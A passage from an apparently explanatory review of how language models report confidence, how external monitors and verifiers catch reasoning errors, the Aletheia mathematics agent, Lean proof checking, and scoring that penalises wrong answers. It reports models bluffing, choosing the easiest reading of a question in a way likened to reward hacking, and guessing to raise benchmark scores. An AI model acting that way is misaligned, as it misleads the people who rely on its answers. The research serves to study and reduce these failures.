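The last column measures how well the on-track figure separates steps before the first error from the error and the steps after it. Late steps are more likely to follow an error, so even the step number alone has an AUROC of 0.69–0.74. When Theron removed this effect by comparing only steps with the same number, the on-track figure's AUROC was close to chance. Confidence was just as high one step before and one step after the step Claude marked as the error, so Claude's mistakes in locating the errors don't explain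 the result.

The on-track figure also didn't reflect accumulating risk. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%. But the models wrote almost the same number for both percentages.

### Inserting doubt at right and wrong steps

Theron then tested whether the models would respond to doubt they had not expressed themselves. A program cut off an attempt just after the first wrong step, set both percentages to either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times. In half of the runs, the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the on-track figure was below 50%. Theron repeated the procedure on correct steps to measure how false alarms affected accuracy. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

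| Model | Instruction to re-examine | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Correct step, 95% tag | Correct step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
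| Mistral 7B | Yes | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | No | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

Without the instruction, a 10% confidence tag placed at the error raised the success rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points. The tag gave no hint of what was wrong, so the models must already have been able to make some of these corrections. They rarely made them unprompted because their own confidence percentages almost never signalled a problem, so Theron argues that the main bottleneck is detecting errors.

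The models also had trouble repairing errors. When the program added a sentence saying that the step contained an error, at most 43% of continuations reached the right answer. The models also didn't check whether the doubt was justified. With the instruction to re-examine, Llama went back over its work in about 92% of continuations after a 10% tag, whether the step was right or wrong. On correct steps, its success rate fell by 22.8 points.

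### Detection or reporting

A model's activations might not reflect an error, or they might reflect it while its stated confidence does not. Theron's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but studies with probes support the second. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe that distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. This gap between the internal signal and stated confidence appeared in three model families, in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

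The probe may succeed partly by recognizing hard problems. Its AUROC was already 0.79 after the first step, when many of the eventual errors had probably not yet happened. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested error detection more directly by inserting errors into the text that five models were working from. A probe detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98, while the models' stated confidence was of little use. But the probe did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer, so it would be a poor guide to which answers to reject.

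### How precise a monitor must be

A separate monitor could supply the doubt that the model fails to express. Whether this helps depends on the monitor's precision π, the share of flagged steps that really are wrong. Let G be the gain in success rate from doubting a wrong step and L the loss from doubting a correct one. The average effect of a flag is positive when

π·G − (1 − π)·L > 0,

which rearranges to

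π > L / (G + L).

For Llama without the instruction, G is 10.2 points and L is 13.0, so more than 56% of flags must be right. The same calculation gives these minimum values for all four models:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 44.6% | 20.5% |

In the 1,000-output example at the start, only 47% of the monitor's rejections were right. That precision would be enough for Qwen and Phi-4 but would make Llama and Mistral worse. The lowest figure, 20.5% for Phi-4, is uncertain because it depends on a small sample of correct steps.

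These thresholds are probably too low for Llama. Theron measured the gain against a 95% tag, but a real monitor would replace whatever percentage the model had written. With its own percentages, Llama recovered from 13.4% of errors, which reduces the gain from 10.2 points to 7.4. If the loss stays the same, the minimum precision rises to about 64%.

False alarms also accumulate over a long solution. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, a solution with five correct steps before its first error has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The harm from a false alarm depends on the model. Without the instruction, a single false alarm lowered Qwen's success rate by only 3.5 points.

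### An external monitor that stops faulty reasoning

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that reads a model's reasoning while the model is still writing. A second language model receives the problem and all the steps so far, and judges the newest step. Its prompt describes six kinds of error:

- misreading the problem
- a logical fallacy
- a calculation error
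- a loop
- drifting off the subject
- a conclusion without supporting steps

The prompt also tells the monitor not to flag guesses or questions that the first model is only exploring. When the monitor finds an error, it quotes the faulty passage, names the type of error and halts the first model.

The monitor was tested on 600 faulty solutions in which human annotators had marked the first error. With Gemini 3 Flash as the second model, it found that error in 92% of them. The best existing method, a model trained to score steps in mathematics, found it in 74%. The list of error types made a large difference, since Gemini 3 Flash found only 59% with a plainer prompt. The monitor was least accurate on logical fallacies, where it found 77%.

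The monitor raised false alarms on 2.07% of the correct solutions in one collection and 5.75% in another. If 200 of 1,000 solutions contained an error, it would flag about 184 of those at the right step and raise at most about 46 false alarms, a precision of roughly 80%. That would meet nearly all of the minimums calculated from Theron's results. However, two-thirds of the test solutions came from deliberate attacks on the model, such as misleading examples in the prompt, and precision could be lower for ordinary mistakes. Nobody has yet combined this monitor with Theron's inserted doubt.

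Halting prevents a wrong answer without producing a right one. With the monitor on, GPT-4o's accuracy on two standard tests stayed within half a point of its usual level. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 1.8 points on school mathematics and lost 2.7 on general knowledge. The benefit was much clearer under attack. When one method was used to plant false reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the attacker's answer 89% of the time without the monitor and 0.5% with it.

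The monitor needs access to the raw reasoning as the model produces it, so it works with models that an operator runs directly and with services that expose their reasoning, but not with services that return only a summary or a final answer. It also counts an answer without supporting steps as an error even if it is right, so a model that could solve a problem without writing out the steps would trigger false alarms. Another option is to check a finished proof in a separate pass, as the mathematics agent Aletheia does.

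### Small models outside mathematics

Models also state high confidence outside mathematics. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. On average, they gave a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers. Asking for one of ten verbal categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain", did not solve the problem, and five of the models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly under that prompt. Cacioli used only one prompt of each kind, so a better one might work.

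The same weakness affects a widely used model. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model that Apple lets developers build into apps. It has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, typically without a person or a second model to check its output. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. About 68% of its answers were both wrong and stated with at least 80% confidence.

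Users had no other way to spot the errors. A classifier trained on 15 visible features of confident answers, including length, hedging words and stated confidence, separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55). The model also abstained at the wrong times, confidently answering 69% of questions that rested on a false premise but refusing to summarize 18% of harmless texts.

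The remedy was to sample five answers to each question and abstain when they disagreed too much. This needs no access to the model's internals. On 103 factual questions, it had these effects:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| With the check | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The check raised the accuracy of delivered answers from 43% to 83%, but it also removed nearly half of the correct answers. On 76 questions with false premises, the number of confident but made-up answers fell from 57 to 2. Like semantic entropy, the check multiplies the computation needed, which drains a phone's battery, and it misses errors that the model repeats.

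### Frontier models

Theron warns that the results may not extend to models with more than 70 billion parameters or to models trained to reason at length. Tests of frontier models from 2026 show that some give much more useful confidence figures for finished answers, but the evidence for work in progress is less encouraging.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having seen a particular place or object. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than the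 guessing baseline. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't isolate how well a model judges itself.

More reasoning does not reliably improve the figures. GPT-5 scored better at standard and high reasoning effort than at low effort. But *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on logic questions was substantially less calibrated after it worked through them than before.

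Frontier models can differ greatly in how well their stated confidence identifies errors on the same task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had agents answer 41 questions about financial documents three times each. When only the relevant documents were available, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, of which 83% were correct. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence would have removed none of them. For Claude Fable 5, the same threshold would have rejected 26 answers and lowered the error rate from 10.6% to 5.2%. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true error rates were probably lower.

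*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test to Theron's on frontier models. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. At three points in each attempt, another copy of the same model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate, a quarter of the way through | Average estimate, three quarters through | AUROC at these two points |
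|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 0.49, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 0.62, 0.52 |

Unlike the confidence of Theron's small models, these estimates fell substantially. But they fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so a program that stopped attempts when confidence dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded. The test doesn't show whether a frontier model's stated confidence would fall at its own first error, because the estimates came from a separate copy and the researchers did not locate individual mistakes.

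Asking the copy to look for bugs in the finished work, rather than just judge whether it was correct, made the estimates less overconfident. It also raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, though with only 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad work by almost the same amount, so an operator could make the same correction by rescaling the original numbers.

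## Aletheia: a mathematics agent that returns "no solution found"

A research-level proof can run to dozens of pages, and sometimes only a few people can check it. Language models write such proofs much faster than those people can read them. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten unpublished problems from their own research as a test called FirstProof. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved perhaps eight of the problems but produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

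Google DeepMind designed its mathematics agent, Aletheia, to withhold doubtful proofs. The agent runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of the Gemini language model that reasons at length. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solved problems in return for greater accuracy, because they have little time to check proofs.

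### How the loop works

Aletheia consists of a generator, a verifier and a reviser, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, show how a problem passes through them:

1. The generator writes a candidate proof in ordinary mathematical language.
2. The verifier reads the candidate and looks for flaws.
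3. If the verifier approves the proof, Aletheia delivers it.
4. If the proof needs minor fixes, the reviser makes them and returns the new version to the verifier.
5. If the proof has a critical flaw, the generator starts again.

The loop also ends after a preset number of attempts, when Aletheia returns "No solution found". The verifier is the monitor, and the generator and reviser together are the base model. The fallback is to give no answer, which leaves the mathematician no worse off than before.

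Aletheia can search the web, which changes which errors the verifier has to catch. Without search, the model often cited papers that did not exist. After training to use search, it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for results they do not contain. In one answer, it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it.

The loop also gives flawed proofs several chances to pass. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves 5% of flawed proofs, and the generator writes ten flawed proofs of the same statement. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A higher limit on attempts helps Aletheia solve more problems but also lets through more errors.

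### Why the verifier does not see the reasoning

Deep Think writes a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Feng and colleagues noticed that when they separated the finished proof from this reasoning and gave the model suitable instructions, it could find flaws it had overlooked while writing the proof. This fits Theron's finding that models rarely express doubt at the step where they go wrong. Feng and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain what they noticed.

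One possible explanation is that training encourages the model to guess or bluff. When a model has to solve a problem, training may reward a convincing proof even if one step is doubtful. The model presumably has less to gain from bluffing when it only has to judge a proof.

The other explanation is that the reasoning acts as misleading evidence. A language model's judgement depends on all the text it has been given, so several pages of argument leading up to a false step can make that step seem much more probable than it would on its own. Chakrabarti proposed a similar explanation for made-up biographies, in which one invented detail makes the next seem natural.

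An experiment could help separate these hypotheses by showing a separate verifier the reasoning as well. The verifier should then miss more flaws if misleading context is the cause, but seeing the reasoning should matter much less if the cause is bluffing. Feng and colleagues do not report such a test, or any measurement of the effect of hiding the reasoning alone. They did run plain Deep Think, with the same base model, on 13 problems that Aletheia had solved, and it solved eight with about twice the computation. This is evidence that the agent as a whole helps, though the choice of problems favoured Aletheia.

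Other developers also separate the generator from the verifier. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the agent Rethlas, whose generator keeps its notes and failed attempts between rounds. Each submission goes to a new verifier, which receives only the proof and its references and accepts the proof only if it finds no critical errors or gaps. Liu compares the verifier to a journal referee, who has no stake in the proof being true. However, a verifier that runs on the same model as the generator may make the same mistakes.

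### Results on four sets of problems

| Problems | Share answered | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-style problems | 97% (29) | 96% |
| PhD-level exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| 700 open Erdős problems | 30% (212) | 31.5% (6.5% for the intended question) |
| 10 FirstProof problems, version A | 60% (6) | 67% (4) |
| 10 FirstProof problems, version B | 60% (6) | 83% (5) |

Human experts graded all the answers. The PhD-level exercises come from an internal Google DeepMind collection, so outsiders can't repeat that test. Although Aletheia withheld answers to more than 40% of the exercises, it scored about 46% on the whole collection, compared with at most about 38% for Deep Think without the loop, according to a graph published by Luong and Mirrokni.

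The Erdős problems are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open, as they report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Aletheia returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, narrowed these down to 27, which specialists then examined closely. The team could not definitively grade 12 of the 212, often because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

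The mathematicians thus had 212 solutions to read instead of up to 700, but only 13 were useful. Nine of those matched solutions already in the literature, and the specialists thought none of the other four was substantial enough for a research paper.

Grading was partly a matter of opinion. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, but the fifth rejected it because an important step relied on "standard comparison theorems" without specifying which ones. The mathematicians couldn't settle the disagreement, so the team published the output of a different run.

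### Two versions on FirstProof

In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Aletheia the ten FirstProof problems, whose human proofs were not yet public. Version A used a model from February 2026, and version B used one from January.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
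| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in the published result, which counts the better version's answer to each. The researchers, not the agent, chose the better answer, and they acknowledge that this drew on their own expertise. A mathematician who used only version A would have received six proofs, two of them bad, with nothing to distinguish those two from the four good ones.

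Version A's proof for problem 7 relied on the rule that the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, is even if a symmetry swaps the shape's points in pairs and leaves none in place. This rule holds only for shapes that meet certain finiteness conditions, which the proof never established. Problem 7 took far more computation than any other, partly because candidate solutions needed more rounds to pass the verifier.

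The researchers also had Deep Think review every output as a journal referee would and rate the proof correct, fixable or wrong. This check rejected version B's proof for problem 3, which Aletheia's own verifier had approved. It rated version A's proof for problem 7 fixable and produced a revised proof that was still critically flawed. It approved version A's inadequate answer to problem 8 and version B's answer to problem 5, which addressed the wrong question.

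OpenAI submitted proofs that experts regard as correct for two of the problems Aletheia left unanswered, 4 and 6, though its model had some human guidance. The published results don't show whether Aletheia's generator failed to find proofs for these problems or its verifier rejected good ones. *Bolzano* (2026), which describes a later agent for open problems, warns that screening can miss useful output, so a run with no approved result does not prove that the agent failed.

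### Why precision falls as problems get harder

In the 1,000-output example at the start, improving the base model meant that a larger share of the monitor's rejections were false alarms. The reverse happens on hard problems, where most candidate proofs are wrong and even the small share whose errors are missed can outnumber the correct ones.

Let p be the share of candidates that are right, a the share of right ones that the verifier accepts and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The precision, here the share of delivered proofs that are right, is

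p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·m).

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, express the same relationship as the number of proofs that an expert has to read for each right one:

1 + (1 − p)·m / (p·a).

The table applies both formulas to a verifier that accepts 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones.

| Candidates that are right | Precision | Proofs read per right one |
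|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2% | 16% | 6.4 |

The Erdős results allow a rough estimate of m for Aletheia, if we exclude the 12 ungraded answers. Assuming Aletheia had no correct solution to any of the 488 problems it left unanswered, it delivered a flawed proof for 137 of the 625 problems it could not solve, or 22%. If the same verifier accepted every correct proof and 22% of wrong ones on a set where 90% of candidates were correct, 98% of its answers would be correct. Harder problems alone could therefore explain the drop from 96% correct on olympiad problems to 31.5% on Erdős problems, with no change in the verifier.

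The verifier probably got worse too. Errors are harder to spot in unfamiliar mathematics, and hard problems lead to more attempts, each of which might be wrong and still pass the verifier. The Erdős test also used a November 2025 model that was substantially weaker than the models used in the other tests.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

Of the 63 technically correct Erdős solutions, 50 were mathematically empty because Aletheia had interpreted the problem in a way that Erdős did not intend. Suppose someone asks for whole numbers that satisfy x³ + y³ = z³ but forgets to say that they must be positive. Then x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 is a correct solution, and checking the arithmetic would confirm it, but the intended question has no solution.

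Even the strictest proof checker can't catch this failure, because every step of the proof is valid but it proves the wrong statement. Another monitor would have to compare that statement with what the questioner meant, which may not be written down anywhere.

Most of the misreadings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website explains which meanings it uses, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those explanations. Including them seems like an easy improvement, though it wouldn't solve the whole problem. Feng and colleagues also found that Aletheia tends to choose whichever reading is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that nobody meant it. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task without achieving its purpose.

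Sometimes the written question was wrong. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to problem 75 as written. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated it there, though he had stated it correctly in two other papers. Feng and colleagues report that the longest and hardest part of their study, harder than checking the proofs, was finding out whether solutions addressed the intended problem and whether they were already in the literature.

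### Checking proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the definitions, statement and proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms. This rules out nearly all the logical errors that a language-model verifier might miss.

A rejection carries much less information. An informal proof may be right even if nobody has translated it, especially if it relies on results that are not yet available in Lean. For this reason, the Erdős study used a natural-language verifier. Lean proofs can also be hard to read. In January 2026, an AI system solved Erdős problem 728 with a proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a human-checked account of that proof, written because the original gave confidence in the result but was hard to understand.

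In March 2026, Feng and colleagues wrote that formal systems could not yet even express the questions of interest at most research frontiers. But Liu lists ten open problems that OpenAI had solved by August, all with Lean proofs. In November, L. Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and released as a Lean formalization reportedly about 17 million lines long.

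Lean does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. In *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent translated 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all of the translations were valid Lean, but only about 57–62% preserved the original meaning. A correct proof of an unfaithful translation could leave the original question open. To reduce this risk, the agent has a language model compare each main statement with its source before any proof begins, but this brings back the kind of judgement that Lean was meant to replace. Humans also find it difficult to judge whether a translation is faithful. After OpenAI published a 230,000-line Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow in September, mathematicians disputed whether its formal statement captured the informal one.

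The two kinds of verifier can work together. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, about half of them unverified. Within days, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14. Chen and colleagues then used their agent to complete Lean proofs for three of the results that OpenAI's system had not finished verifying.

### Step-by-step checks of Aletheia's proofs

A natural-language verifier can also be made stricter. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an agent that has to expand each step of a proof before accepting it. The agent works as follows:

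1. It splits the proof into single deductions and marks each one as open.
2. For each deduction, it writes out the full argument and lists what comes from earlier in the proof, what comes from outside sources and what is trivial.
3. It marks the step as verified only if the argument is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source.
4. It marks the step as flawed only if it can point to a specific error, which it then re-examines.
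5. It accepts the proof if every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive rounds.

Sun used 21 expert-judged proofs of FirstProof problems. Ten were Aletheia's, and all but its proof for problem 7 were valid. The table shows each method's average over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
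|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 judges the whole proof, with strict instructions | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 |

Only the step-level agent rejected Aletheia's flawed proof for problem 7. The others repeatedly approved it, apparently because its false claim about unfamiliar mathematics was written in a rigorous style. However, the step-level agent also rejected three of Aletheia's nine valid proofs. In version B's proof for problem 7, it refused to assume a property that specialists take for granted. It accepted the same proof once it had the official solution.

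Reading the proofs one sentence at a time gave the same overall accuracy, 18 out of 21. The agent only caught one more invalid proof and wrongly rejected one more valid one, which is better if accepting an invalid proof does more harm than rejecting a valid one. But rejecting all ten invalid proofs is weak evidence of a low miss rate. By the binomial bound used for image classifiers, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

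The proofs and the discussion about them were also public. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed exposure to this material, but a model could have learned it during training. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun gave it a simple prompt to look for flaws and gaps. Sun suspects this was partly due to such exposure.

### Later agents in 2026

Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, divides the verifier's work between a proposer and a validator. Finding an error requires searching the whole proof, while checking a possible error requires looking at only one place. The proposer splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible errors in each. The validator examines each possible error several times, each time classifying it as unreal, minor or substantial. A proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any possible error receives, and the system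 rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

The researchers tested OSVerify on solutions to FirstProof problems with a deliberately weak model, gpt-oss-120b. With the share of valid solutions rejected limited to 5%, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid solutions, compared with 36% for a simple vote among repeated judgements. Extra training for the validator raised OSVerify's rejection rate to 62%. The researchers did not address calibration, so the 5% limit may not hold for problems outside the test.

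With a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the team examined. Liu, who also worked on OSVerify, reports that experts confirmed the mistakes but that the main conclusions still held after revision. A verifier that rejected every paper with an error would have discarded all 11 results.

Missed errors matter more when an agent builds new proofs on its earlier ones. Liu describes an agent, Danus, that stores each result its verifier approves as a fact that later proofs can use. In one run, it collected 3,157 facts, and the final theorem depended on 499 of them. If each approved fact independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of those 499 was false. Danus can withdraw a false fact and everything that depends on it, but only after the error has been found.

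FirstProof has also changed to take account of wrong answers. Its organizers did not grade answers to the first ten problems, but *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a formal test on ten new problems, with human referees. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports the results of an agent of the same name, in which some models write proofs and others criticize them. Referees judged six of its solutions correct apart from minor revisions, asked for major revisions to one, and rejected two. A technical fault kept it from answering the tenth problem.

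In the third batch, from October 2026, a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this scoring accounts for the effort of reading an incorrect proof. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, Chow's reasoning for cheque readers implies that an agent should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

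ProofCouncil solved nine of these ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems. Even though Siege declined half the problems, only three of the five solutions it submitted (60%) counted as correct, compared with at least 90% of ProofCouncil's.

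## AA-Omniscience: scoring and training models to decline to answer

In the third FirstProof batch, a blank answer scored higher than a wrong one. Most tests of language models give both zero, so an unsure model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. They developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, takes a similar approach and subtracts points for wrong answers.

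### Why learning from text leads to false statements

A language model first learns to continue text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to false statements even if every training text is true. Their proof compares writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. The judging test is an equal mix of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and false ones picked at random. The model can act as the judge by accepting any statement that it would write with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The two error rates are then related by

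writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. The first is to accept a false one. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the judging test, but a model that accepts it also writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. The second is to reject a valid statement. A well-calibrated model gives the statements it rejects about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones among them can take up at most V/E of this, so most of the rest goes to false statements.

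For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't judge whether a date is right for someone whose birthday it has never seen. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once, because that share indicates how many facts never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely be wrong about capital cities, which training texts mention many times.

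These results apply to a model that has only learned to continue text. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know", and a model that always said so would make no errors. The second half of the argument is about why models still guess after this training.

### Why most tests reward guessing

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a refusal to answer earns zero, an answer with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for "I don't know". Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

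The researchers show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that Obeso and colleagues used to test their probes.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

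Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose models and training methods by scores like these. A method that removes many errors but also a few right answers therefore appears to make the model worse.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

Their remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −L for an error. A model with a probability p of being right should answer if

p − (1 − p)·L > 0,

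which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L).

To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold t, the test designer sets L / (1 + L) = t and solves for L:

L = t / (1 − t).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The table shows the average score for answering at different levels of confidence.

| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
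| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 |

The penalty for an error is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. This is a form of Chow's rule for cheque readers. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 0 points for an error and t points for declining, where t is the threshold. If t is 0.75, a model should decline when it is less than 75% likely to be right, because declining guarantees 0.75 points.

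The newer part of the proposal is to state the scoring in the question itself, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. They tested it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models and a simple monitor, in which the model answers twice and judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines. Each cell below shows the average score without and with this check.

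| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four based on penalized scores. The penalty favors the check even when the models aren't told about the penalty. Even without the check, all four models scored higher when told about the penalty. With few exceptions, they also declined more often as the stated threshold rose, though not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, the score for declining every question.

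Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improves accuracy by one or two points when the prompt says that errors carry no penalty. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because they changed the procedure for this case so that the model picks the better of its two answers and never declines.

### Objections to the remedy

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing will still matter even if better models with web search eventually get nearly everything right, because some questions will always be unanswerable, such as a person's birthday that nobody has published. Guessing on those questions will still raise a model's expected score if only accuracy counts.

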